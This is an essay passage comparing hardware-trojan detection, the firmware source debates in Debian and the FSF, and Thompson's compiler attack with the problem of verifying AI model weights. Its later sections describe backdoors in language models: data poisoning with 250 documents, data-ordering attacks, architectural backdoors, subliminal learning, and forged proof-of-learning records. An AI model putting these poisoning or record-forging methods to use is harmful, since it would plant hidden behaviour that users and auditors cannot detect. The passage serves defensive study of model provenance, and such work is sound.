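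The main difficulty is that genuine chips of one design draw different amounts of power, because transistors from the same foundry differ slightly in size and composition. Suppose the chips draw 1 watt on average, with a standard deviation of 2%, or 20 milliwatts. A trojan that occupies 0.01% of the chip might add 0.1 milliwatts, which is 1/200 of that standard deviation. Repeating the measurement averages out instrument noise but not this variation, because each chip's differences are permanent.

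Agrawal and colleagues used signal processing to find features of the power signal that vary little among genuine chips. This helps, but Chakraborty and colleagues judged in *MERO* that fingerprinting works best on trojans larger than about 0.1% of the chip, and that an attacker can build a trojan from a few gates. They saw logic tests as a complement to fingerprinting. Logic tests can catch a trojan of a few gates because the correct output is the same for every chip. They also make the trojan's circuitry switch more, which strengthens its fingerprint.

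Fingerprinting also needs some clean chips. If the foundry altered the whole batch, taking a few apart will reveal the problem, but the inspector will have no clean chip to compare against. Two papers from 2026 try to detect trojans without a reference chip. Both used a probe held over the chip on an FPGA board to record its radio emissions while it ran a standard encryption circuit, AES-128.

Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, recorded a chip's electromagnetic emissions during 1,000 encryptions for each of four trojans. They turned each recording into a picture of its frequencies over time, then used an image-recognition network and further statistics to reduce the picture to a single number. Software then checked whether the numbers formed one group or two. It found one group for the clean circuit and two for each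 trojan, because the chip's emissions changed while the trojan was active.

This works only if the trojan activates often during the measurement. The method calls a chip suspicious only if at least 20% of the recordings look abnormal, but Tahghigh and Salmani expect a triggered trojan to show up in as few as 2% to 5% of them. By their description, one of their trojans was active in about 106 of the 1,000 encryptions. The method flagged that chip only because the software put 21% of the recordings in the abnormal group, about twice as many as it should have.

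The other paper, Tahghigh and Salmani's *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels* (2026), looks for trojans that are always on and need no trigger. They analyzed each recording over time windows of different lengths. For the clean circuit, the statistical pattern varied from run to run and with the length of the window. A trojan that leaked the key made the pattern much more uniform. A second trojan, a loop of 101 gates that switched continuously, had this effect mainly in short windows. The difference is clear partly because they also measured the same circuit without a trojan on the same kind of board, a comparison that a buyer with only the suspect chip can't make. Tahghigh and Salmani also warn that probe position and surrounding noise affect the measurements. Both papers are early laboratory work on a single type of circuit.

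### Electron-microscope images compared with the layout

An inspector who can see every gate can find a trojan without triggering it. A chip's logic is built from *standard cells*, ready-made gates that the designer picks from the foundry's library. The layout file records which cell belongs at each position, so an inspector can photograph the chip and check each cell against the file.

In 2023 researchers in Bochum and their colleagues published a test of this method on four real chips, each from a different generation of manufacturing technology. Engineers name these generations by a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers meaning smaller transistors. One team, the attackers, made ten changes per chip, adding cells where the layout had only filler or replacing one cell with another. The other team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were. Nobody could alter the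 finished chips, so the attackers altered the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, which had the same effect for the team doing the comparison.

The inspectors ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer, then took several thousand overlapping images of it. Software aligned the images with the layout and cropped out a picture of each cell. To find added cells, it searched the filler areas for *vias*, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Filler cells have no vias. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's picture with a reference picture of the type named in the layout.

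| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cells in the chip** | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| **Changes found** | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Changes missed** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **False alarms** | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| **Hours of imaging** | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the images were poorest. There were 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to look at each one. Dirt caused some of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

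Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images with a better method. They worked out the typical via positions for each cell type from 50 examples. Their software flags a cell if another type's pattern fits it better than that of the type named in the layout. It found all 40 changes, with fewer false alarms on three of the chips but many more on the 65 nm chip, where bright spots in the images looked like vias. The images therefore held enough information to catch the three changes missed in 2023, but an attacker who knows the method can choose cells that look the same and do different things.

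This is the strongest result in hardware-trojan detection. The inspectors checked every cell, so using a rare trigger didn't help the attackers. But the method has three drawbacks that the detection rate doesn't reflect.

Photographing a chip's circuitry destroys the chip, so an inspector can check only a sample and has to assume that the rest match. If an attacker has altered 1% of a shipment, examining ten chips gives about a 10% chance of catching an altered one, and a 95% chance requires examining about 300. Any sample would usually reveal a change to the masks, because the foundry prints every chip from them, but would probably miss a few finished chips swapped in transit.

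Inspecting a chip this way is also slow. The area examined on the 28 nm chip was slightly under one square millimeter. At the same rate, one microscope would need about five months to examine a chip of 100 square millimeters, an ordinary size for a processor.

This inspection also depends on the layout being trustworthy. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that the original layout is free of backdoors. If a core that the designer bought already contained a trojan, the finished chip would still match the layout.

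### Searching the netlist for suspicious logic

A company that buys a core as a netlist has no trusted design to compare it with, but it can still search for logic that seems to serve no purpose. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) describes such a search, called unused circuit identification (UCI). UCI assumes that an attacker keeps a trojan inactive during testing. It runs the designer's tests and looks for pairs of signals, one dependent on the other, whose values matched in every test. It flags the logic between them because a plain wire could have replaced that logic without changing any test result.

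Take a signal *i* that should pass through the circuit unchanged, and two trigger signals t<sub>0</sub> and t<sub>1</sub> that are never both 1 during testing. An attacker could write

y = i AND (t<sub>0</sub> NAND t<sub>1</sub>)

A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. In every test the part in brackets is 1, so *y* equals *i*, and UCI flags the two gates. When both trigger signals are 1, *y* becomes 0 whatever *i* is.

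Now suppose the circuit is meant to invert *i*, and the attacker writes

y = i NAND (t<sub>0</sub> NAND t<sub>1</sub>)

The attacker has changed one gate. In the tests, *y* is always the opposite of *i*, as it should be, but the trigger forces *y* to 1. If the tests cover the ordinary inputs well, no signal in this circuit always equals another signal that it depends on, so UCI flags nothing.

In *Defeating UCI* (2011), Sturton, Hicks and two colleagues used a program to find circuits of this kind. Two of the four had helped to invent UCI. The program went through the possible circuits of up to three gates and kept those that hid a second behavior, passed the tests and escaped UCI. The team built one of these circuits into Leon3, an open-source processor. Any ordinary program could then take full control of the machine by running a secret sequence of instructions, and UCI did not flag the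 change. The team saw no easy fix and argued that any search that relies only on test cases to define correct behavior will have the same problem, since no set of tests is complete.

A later method, FANCI, doesn't use the designer's tests. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues describe it in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* as a search for nearly unused circuits. For each signal, it estimates how often changing one input would change the result. In a four-way AND, an input matters only when the other three are all 1, or one case in eight. In a 64-way AND, which an attacker might use to recognize a secret number, each input matters in one case out of 2<sup>63</sup>. FANCI flags logic whose inputs have so little influence.

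FANCI caught every trojan in a widely used public collection, but other researchers soon designed trojans that it missed. These trojans spread the trigger over several clock cycles, checking a few bits in each one and storing the result. Each piece of the trigger is as small as ordinary logic, and its inputs affect its output just as much, so FANCI doesn't flag it.

Netlist searches are attractive for weights because they need neither a reference nor a working trigger. But their record shows that once a detector is public, an attacker can run it on a trojan and redesign the trojan until the detector misses it.

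### Leaving no room for a trojan

Some designers try to prevent trojans instead of finding them. A foundry that adds gates needs empty space for them and free tracks for the wires, so a tightly packed layout should be harder to alter. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested this with 7 nm technology and commercial design software. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, hardened the layouts of six encryption circuits. Three attackers then tried to insert 36 trojans designed to leak keys, corrupt data or waste power. The designers spent about 3,240 hours and the attackers about 1,080.

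The designers packed the circuits much more tightly without making them slower or breaking any manufacturing rule. On one circuit, CAST, the best team closed every gap of 20 or more adjacent free positions. The attackers' two milder methods then failed on it, but their most aggressive method added a key-leaking trojan without breaking any layout rule. Across the contest, that method inserted every trojan into every hardened layout.

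Tight packing still made the attackers' work harder. Most of the insertions broke timing or manufacturing rules, so many of the altered chips might not have worked, or someone at the foundry might have noticed. The attackers avoided timing violations, layout violations or both in only a few cases. Knechtel and colleagues barred both sides from using filler cells, which designers commonly put into empty space, and nobody manufactured the designs. The contest shows that a buyer can't skip inspection just because a layout looks full.

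### Trojans outside the laboratory

Researchers built or simulated every trojan described so far, and some have manufactured working chips with trojans in them. But no company or government has publicly shown a commercial chip with a malicious circuit that a foundry or supplier secretly added. People often cite two cases as examples, but both are disputed.

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Actel sold to military and industrial customers. They extracted a secret key by measuring the chip while sending commands to its debugging port. They said the key unlocked undocumented functions that let someone read the customer's design or change its protection. Some early news reports blamed China, but the researchers had no evidence of that. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied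 that the chip had no feature designed to get around the customer's security. It said the factory used an internal test mode, which shipped chips would enter only with the customer's passcode. Other security engineers thought the maker had probably left in a debugging function. An undocumented way in is dangerous whoever put it there, but this one is weak evidence of sabotage by a supplier.

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added a tiny chip to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found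 no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, again citing sources in government and industry. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Even if the story is right, it describes adding a part to a circuit board, which is easier than altering the inside of a chip.

This record could mean that attackers seldom use hardware trojans, because software is easier to attack. It could also mean that trojans exist and nobody has found them, as one would expect if detection works poorly. The public evidence can't settle which is right. Either way, every detection rate in this field comes from trojans that researchers made, often by swapping cells or choosing signals at random. A skilled attacker would choose more carefully, and nobody knows how well the methods would detect the resulting trojans.

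### Why weights should be easier to inspect

Supporters of inspection can reply that much of what went wrong with chips was physical, and that weights are only a file.

A program can read every number in a large model's file within minutes, with no errors. The Bochum researchers needed a day or two of microscope time for each chip and still had to deal with dust and blurred images. Manufacturing variation between chips can also hide a small trojan's effect on power consumption, whereas copies of a weights file are identical. An inspector who has a clean version of the file can find a change to a single weight by comparing the two.

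Chip inspectors face a sampling problem because photographing a chip destroys it and reveals little about the next one in the box. Inspecting a model avoids this problem because the file is easy to copy, and examining one copy covers every copy with the same hash. The second view can therefore borrow from the first: a laboratory could spend months on one file and sign its findings, and anyone could check that their own copy is the file it examined.

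A neural network is also easier to test than a chip. An inspector can run a thousand copies at once, start each from the same state, and record the activity of every neuron on every input. On a finished chip, most internal signals are out of reach, which is why some of the trojans in *MERO* fired unnoticed. In a network, the inspector can also switch off a group of neurons and see what changes, or calculate how to alter an input to make a chosen neuron more active. *MERO* had to flip one input bit at a time and see whether it helped, but for a neural network, one calculation gives the effect of a small change in every part of the input, at least for images and other inputs that can vary smoothly.

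None of these advantages holds for a chip. They help most with methods that failed on chips for physical reasons, as fingerprinting did. They help much less with rare triggers. Running a thousand copies in parallel cuts testing time by a factor of a thousand, but if each trigger signal has a probability of 0.01, adding two signals multiplies the number of tests by 10,000. Each test also takes far longer on a large language model than on a chip. The attacker has the same easy access, so someone who trains a backdoored model can run every published detector on it before release, much as Sturton and colleagues' program checked its circuits against UCI.

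Being able to read weights exactly also helps less than the success with microscope images suggests. The Bochum researchers could identify wrong cells because they had the layout file, which showed which cell belonged in each place. They could not have told from an image alone whether a gate was malicious. Weights come with no such file. An inspector can sometimes compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, but the base model may itself contain the backdoor.

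## Third view: require the source and a rebuild

The inspectors in Bochum had a layout file to compare each chip with. People who hold the third view want AI developers to supply the equivalent for weights, namely the training data and code. An outsider could then retrain the model and compare the result with the published file. An exact match would be strong evidence that the weights came only from that data and code. Neither a signature nor a backdoor scan can establish this.

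Programmers have long demanded source code for firmware, and have mostly had to do without it.

### Is firmware a program or data?

According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Freeing the Linux kernel*, the Linux kernel has contained firmware blobs since about 1996, typically for wireless cards and other peripherals. Alexandre Oliva, who helped found Free Software Foundation Latin America (FSFLA), argues that these blobs make the whole kernel non-free because nobody outside the maker has their source. Since 2008, FSFLA has maintained Linux-libre, a version of the kernel without them. FSFLA's *GNU Linux-libre 7.1-gnu* says the project removes blobs and leaves it to others to write free replacements, so some hardware doesn't work with it. The work keeps growing as Linux does, and *GNU Linux-libre 7.2-gnu* (Freedo, 2026) lists new blob names that the project had to remove from graphics drivers in August.

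When the FSF certifies hardware, it makes an exception for firmware on a secondary processor if nobody is meant to change that firmware after the sale, and treats it as part of the circuit. The same binary is therefore acceptable in a read-only chip but unacceptable as a file that the driver loads. This makes sense if the aim is to give users as much control as the maker has. It would be an odd security rule, since the copy in the chip is harder to inspect.

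Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux that many others build on, promises in its Social Contract to remain entirely free software. Its developers settle disputes by project-wide vote. Debian's *General Resolution* (2006) on source code would have required source for every program, whether it runs on the main processor or a secondary one. It lost to the option of further discussion, 136 votes to 149. In another *General Resolution* (2006), the developers voted 271 to 42 to release the next version on time, even with sourceless firmware in it. A formal exception for firmware won a majority, 199 votes to 111, but failed because it would have overridden a founding document and so needed three to one.

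Two years later, one option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2008) defined firmware as data, such as microcode or lookup tables, that makes a hardware component work and does not run on the host's own processor. Such firmware would not have needed source. The option won 180 votes to 169, again short of the three-to-one majority it needed. The winning option let Debian ship firmware without source if it came under a free license, and Debian would assume that the firmware complied with that license until somebody proved otherwise.

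Debian's *General Resolution* (2022) changed the Social Contract so that the official installer could include non-free firmware. This option beat a proposal to keep a separate, fully free installer by 169 votes to 163. The installer has to tell users which firmware it loaded and keep a record of it, and users get security updates for firmware as for any other software. So after 16 years Debian settled for knowing which blobs a machine runs and keeping them up to date, which is close to the first view.

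A file can be dangerous even if the host's processor never executes it. A trojan in a disk drive's firmware can alter every document the drive returns, although the host runs none of the trojan's instructions. The processor doesn't execute model weights either, it only multiplies by them, but they determine what the system does.

### Do weights need their training data?

In April 2025 the Debian developer Mo Zhou applied the argument to AI. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), which Zhou drafted, would have kept freely licensed models out of Debian's main archive if their developers withheld the original training data or training program.

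Supporters began with what models do. *Explain why freedom matters here*, a comment on Debian's development site, gives the example of a program that moderates comments on a website, whose model looks like data but drives the decision about each comment. In *Back to basics*, jzb (2025), an editor at the Linux news site LWN, contrasts models with audio files and PDFs, which Debian also ships but which are content. A speech-to-text model performs a task, and someone could train it to leave out certain words.

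*Re: Proposal – Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), a message to Debian's mailing list, makes the fullest case for this view. Its writer argues that source code should be something people can audit as well as modify. Weights allow some modifications but do not reveal how the model's developers built it or labeled its data. The writer concedes that backdoors are hard to find even in source code, but argues that training data makes finding them possible and that people will write tools to search it. Without the data, finding a backdoor requires reverse engineering.

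Opponents reply that weights are already a form people can work with. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, the LWN reader mb (2025) compared using bare weights to using a closed binary. Another reader, kleptog, answered that a binary is only useful for running, while weights contain everything there is to the model and people can rework them directly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, similarly says that training data is not the equivalent of source code, because AI researchers do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model.

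*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of modification. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model, for example to write lyrics in a particular songwriter's style. Changing the model's architecture or training it afresh requires the training data, which nobody can work out from the weights because training discards information.

The Open Source Initiative compromised by requiring developers to describe their training data but not to release it. *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* calls the data itself "a benefit, not a requirement". An earlier draft, discussed in the Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, asked for enough detail that a skilled person could recreate a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. In the Initiative's account of version 1.0, the preferred form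 for modifying an AI system includes the software that prepared the data, the software that trained the model, and the results of training. The Initiative still considers weights alone insufficient, because outsiders cannot replicate or audit the training.

"Substantially equivalent" is too weak a standard for someone worried about backdoors. A model rebuilt from similar data might be a clean replacement, but all its weights would differ from the original's, so comparing the two would not show whether the original had a backdoor. Debian's background notes to the 2025 proposal acknowledge that a model could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition and still fail Debian's.

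The FSF is stricter. FOSS Force quotes the FSF's position that no machine learning application is free unless all its training data is also free, and Kooyman, in slides for the FSF, says that users should be able to retrain from scratch. The FSF accepts that some developers have good reasons to withhold data. FOSS Force (2025) quotes the FSF as saying that a diagnostic model trained on private medical records would be non-free, but that using it could be ethically excusable.

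Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was underprepared and that nobody knew which packages the rule would affect. Even finding the models was a problem, and Zhou sketched a program that would search Debian's whole archive and ask a person to check certain files, including any JSON or XML file with more than 1,000 numbers. Zhou also planned to use a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, to put a backdoor in a small network and ask people who regard weights as source to repair it by editing the matrices. Hartman withdrew a rival proposal at the same time in *Withdrawing my option* (2025).

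GNU Backgammon, an older program in the archive that plays with a small neural network, shows how differently the rule works for freedom and for security. An earlier message in the same thread (2025) quotes Stefano Zacchiroli, who looked into it. The training program is reportedly available under a free license, and the training data is reportedly available without any declared license. The missing license is a problem under Debian's guidelines, but it would hardly matter to someone looking for a backdoor, who only needs to see the data.

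The dispute is still open. In February 2026, *Re: GR – Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) asked to resubmit a counter-proposal from the year before. Debian's developers voted on AI in August, but their *General Resolution* (2026) concerned contributions that people write with AI's help, and none of its eight options settled whether weights need their training data. In April, the FSF again listed complete training inputs among the things users need, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

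I'd separate two questions here that the free-software debate runs together.

Weights give users a reasonable way to modify a model, since most people who modify models do it by fine-tuning. But users can't tell from the weights what somebody put in the model, including whether it has a backdoor.

### Thompson's compiler and the answer to it

Having the source helps only if the binary came from it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed how this can fail. His attack takes three steps.

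1. Alter the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Alter it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both alterations.
3. Compile this version once, install the binary, and delete the alterations from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, so reviewers will find nothing in it. But anyone who compiles the compiler source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

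David A. Wheeler worked out a defense, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler, T, from an unrelated source. Let *s* be the source code of the suspect compiler C, and write T(s) for the binary that T produces from *s*. The tester computes

X = T(s)
Y = X(s)

and compares Y with C(s), the binary that the suspect compiler makes from its own source. X and C contain different machine instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if C is honest, both carry out the instructions in *s*, so they must turn the same input into the same output, and Y and C(s) will be identical to the last bit. If C inserts a backdoor, C(s) will contain it and Y will not. T may have bugs or even backdoors of its own, as long as it does not contain the same attack. Wheeler used the method on GCC, the main free compiler, with Intel's compiler as T.

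The comparison works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same file, and most software used to compile to a different file each time. Compilers recorded the build time, the folder name, or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. The Reproducible Builds project, which began in Debian in 2013, has removed these differences one by one, and independent machines can now rebuild more than 90% of Debian's packages exactly. An attacker who breaks into one build server can no longer tamper with the binary unnoticed if somebody else rebuilds it and compares the two.

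A rebuild doesn't help if the files used for it already contain the backdoor. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that most Linux systems include. A trusted maintainer had hidden the malicious code in binary test files, and had put the script that activated it only in the official release package, not in the public development history. Anyone who rebuilt XZ from that package would have reproduced the backdoor. Freund found it because logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. But because the files were public, other engineers figured out how the attack worked within days of his warning.

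### Source access without a matching binary

Britain's experience with the Chinese company Huawei shows how useful source review is when nobody can complete the rebuild. In 2010 Huawei opened and paid for an evaluation centre in Banbury, where security-cleared staff examined the source code of equipment that British phone companies were buying. A government-led board began supervising the centre in 2014.

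The staff had the source code but could not show that it had produced the binaries in British networks. The board's 2019 report said that, until Huawei fixed this, nobody could be confident that the centre had examined precisely the right source. It described poor version control and outdated build tools, some of which did not give the same result each time. The source was also hard to review. In the software for one base station, the centre found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state had caused these defects.

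The review was still useful because it exposed many ordinary flaws. But a supplier who wanted to hide a backdoor could have shown the centre clean source and shipped something else. An AI developer could similarly publish a clean dataset and train on a different one. The arrangement may suit models trained on medical records or other data that nobody can publish, since cleared reviewers could examine the data in private. They would still need to determine whether that data produced the weights.

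### What it takes to repeat a training run

Training changes the weights in many small steps. In the simplest method, each step is

w<sub>t+1</sub> = w<sub>t</sub> − η g(w<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t</sub>)

where w<sub>t</sub> holds the weights after *t* steps, B<sub>t</sub> is the batch of examples for the next step, g is the gradient (how the error on that batch changes with each weight), and η sets the size of the step. Every step starts from the result of the one before. To arrive at the same weights, a rebuilder therefore needs the same starting weights, the same settings, and the same examples in the same order. Training programs usually derive the starting weights and the order from a *seed*, a number that sets off the random-number generator.

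The order of the training examples can itself carry an attack. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor using only clean examples, by choosing the order in which the network saw them. A reviewer who read every example would have found nothing wrong. The order is therefore part of the source, and the trainer should not be free to choose it.

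The data is also less fixed than a folder of source files. Developers often publish large image collections as lists of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses change, so someone who downloads a collection later may get different images from the ones the original developer used. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) calculated that $60 could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. Publishing a hash of each image would reveal such changes but would not restore the original images.

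Even with all of this, two runs usually end with different weights. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may add their results in a different order each time. Because of rounding, the order affects the last digits, and that difference carries into every later step of training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that changing a single bit in the starting weights could produce a very different final network. So a rebuilder who gets different weights can't tell an honest run from a dishonest one by the size of the difference. Variation between trojan-free chips hides small trojans from power measurements in much the same way.

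This is also why diverse double-compiling can't be applied to weights without changes. It relies on two untampered compilers built from the same source producing identical output on any machine, but two untampered training programs generally produce different weights on different processors.

Developers can force the processor to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows training. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang et al., 2021) found that deterministic training took up to 746% longer on one type of processor, and up to 241% and 196% longer on two others. The slowdown depended heavily on the network's design and was small for some networks.

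Cost is the larger obstacle. Rebuilding a Debian package usually takes minutes on an ordinary computer. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of processor time. At $2 an hour, one rebuild would cost about $62 million. Somebody would have to pay for that, though a single trustworthy rebuild would be enough for everyone because the rebuilder could sign the result.

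Some developers have released everything a rebuilder would need. Pythia, a set of 16 language models that the research group EleutherAI published in 2023, comes with its data, its code, 154 saved versions of each model, and tools for reconstructing the exact order of the training data. The Allen Institute for AI does much the same for its OLMo models, as does a group of Swiss institutions for Apertus. But open data may not stay open. Pythia's training data included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that its host took down in 2023 after a copyright complaint. These open models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers treat their data as a trade secret and sometimes as a legal liability.

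A rebuild does not reveal a backdoor in the code that describes the network. Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor into a network's architecture and retrained the network from scratch 50 times. Retraining removed backdoors in the weights, but the one in the architecture still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing whenever the trigger was present. Reviewers can at least read the code for the architecture, because it is ordinary source code.

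### Checking a run without repeating all of it

If a full rebuild takes too much compute, a verifier could repeat only parts of it. Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* so that developers could prove they own a model by showing that they trained it. The training record used as proof could also show where the weights came from.

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples went into each step.
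2. The verifier picks some of the intervals, preferring those in which the weights changed most.
3. For each one, the verifier starts from the saved weights, repeats the recorded steps, and accepts if the result is within a distance δ of the next saved weights.

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences, but an attacker can also exploit it. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang and colleagues started with only the finished weights and made up a series of earlier versions. They then adjusted the training examples slightly until repeating each interval landed close enough to the next version. This took less computation than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues found attacks that took even less computation and worked across different settings of the check. They doubted that anyone could build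 a provably secure version without a better theory of how training behaves.

A developer with something to hide has an easier task than a thief, because it did train the model and only needs to leave something out of the record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) showed that, for a batch containing a particular example, it was possible to find another batch without that example that moved the weights almost identically. A developer could therefore produce a plausible record that omits the poisoned examples.

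Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made such forgeries harder. Models do slightly better on examples they were just trained on, so a verifier can check whether each saved version shows this improvement on the data recorded as its most recent training data. Their tests caught all the proof-of-learning attacks then known from published research. A few hundred extra documents among hundreds of millions would produce a much weaker signal.

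Another approach removes the tolerance by making the results match exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, had the trainer compute in higher precision than necessary, round the results, and record which way values near a rounding boundary were rounded. An auditor who follows that record gets exactly the same weights on a different processor. This worked across three types of NVIDIA processor, with an image classifier of 23 million parameters and a language model of 117 million. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, but settling a disagreement then takes little computation. If the trainer and auditor report different final weights, a referee can compare hashes of their weights halfway through the run, then halfway through the half where they diverge, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons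 find the first step where they differ, and the referee has to repeat only that step.

Cryptography can provide a proof of training that a verifier can check quickly without seeing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes such a system. For an image network of 10 million parameters, checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, regardless of how long the training had been. Producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on a batch of 16 images. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and Llama 3.1 405B is over 40,000 times larger than this network.

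### A backdoor from 250 documents

Even if these costs fell to zero and anyone could confirm that a model came from its published data, someone would still have to check the data. A faithful rebuild from poisoned data reproduces the backdoor, as a rebuild of XZ would have.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They mixed in documents that began normally, continued with a short trigger phrase, and ended in random words. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaves as usual. They found that 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20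 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute would take a person about 1,500 years. Sampling doesn't help much. If documents average 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly one in a million is poisoned, and a reviewer would have to read about three million at random for a 95% chance of encountering at least one.

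Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the experiments do not establish whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models or for subtler backdoors, such as inserting flaws into code. Souly and colleagues did find a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. It is reasonable to plan for an attacker who needs hundreds of documents, not millions, and anyone who can edit public web pages might supply that many.

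An automated filter looking for a repeated odd phrase followed by random words would probably have caught these documents, but an attacker who knew about the filter would write less conspicuous ones. Some harmful data may not look odd at all. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked only when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones, so a poisoner on the open web could not easily use the method, though a supplier of synthetic training data might.

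Defenders of open data can accept most of this. They need reviewers to be able to look for the poison once something seems wrong, as engineers did with XZ, but not to find it in advance. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace (2025) already lets users do this for the institute's OLMo models. It takes a passage the model has written and within seconds finds word-for-word matches in trillions of tokens of training data. If users noticed that a certain phrase made a model write nonsense, a search for the phrase would bring up the poisoned documents and often the websites they came from. Developers of other models could then check whether they had used the same pages. When the data is secret, only the developer, who may be the attacker, can search it.

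This reply is sound, but it depends on somebody noticing the backdoor first, and a well-chosen trigger may not appear until the attacker uses it. Finding the bad documents also does not repair the model. Deleting a line of malicious code and recompiling takes minutes, whereas retraining a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B without those documents would take another 30 million hours of processor time. Until the model is retrained, whoever runs it has to decide what it can safely be allowed to do.

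## Fourth view: limit what an unverified part can do

A computer's owner usually has no source code for the firmware in its network card, cannot rebuild that firmware, and has no realistic way to search it for a trojan. The computer still needs the card, so operating system designers try to ensure that even a malicious one can do little harm. The fourth view is that model weights should be treated the same way. A signature doesn't rule out a backdoor that was there at signing, inspection can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, and rebuilding a large model once can cost tens of millions of dollars. People will therefore use many models that nobody has cleared, and the system around such a model should stay safe even if the model has a backdoor.

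Hardware engineers have several ways to tolerate a bad part. Each depends on something else being trustworthy.

### Confining a device with untrusted firmware

A network card writes incoming data straight into the computer's main memory, because passing every byte through the processor would be slow. Without a check, malicious firmware on the card could read passwords from memory or overwrite the operating system. Many computers therefore have a circuit called an IOMMU between devices and memory. The operating system gives the IOMMU a table of the memory each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks requests for any other memory.

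This works if the operating system is trustworthy, the device has no other route to memory, and the table allows no more access than the device needs. In practice the table often allows more. In *Thunderclap*, Markettos and colleagues (2019) built a device that imitated a network card. It let them take control of some computers even with the IOMMU switched on, because the operating systems had left sensitive data in the memory they shared with the card.

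The same problem now arises inside a single package. Many processors consist of several small chips, called chiplets, mounted on a slab of silicon that connects them, and the chiplets may soon come from suppliers the designer doesn't trust. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) reviews a design in which a trusted foundry makes the slab with older, cheaper technology and builds monitors into it. A monitor checks each memory request against a list of permitted addresses and blocks it if the address isn't listed. The slab also contains the circuit that labels each request with its sender, so a chiplet can't send requests under another chiplet's label.

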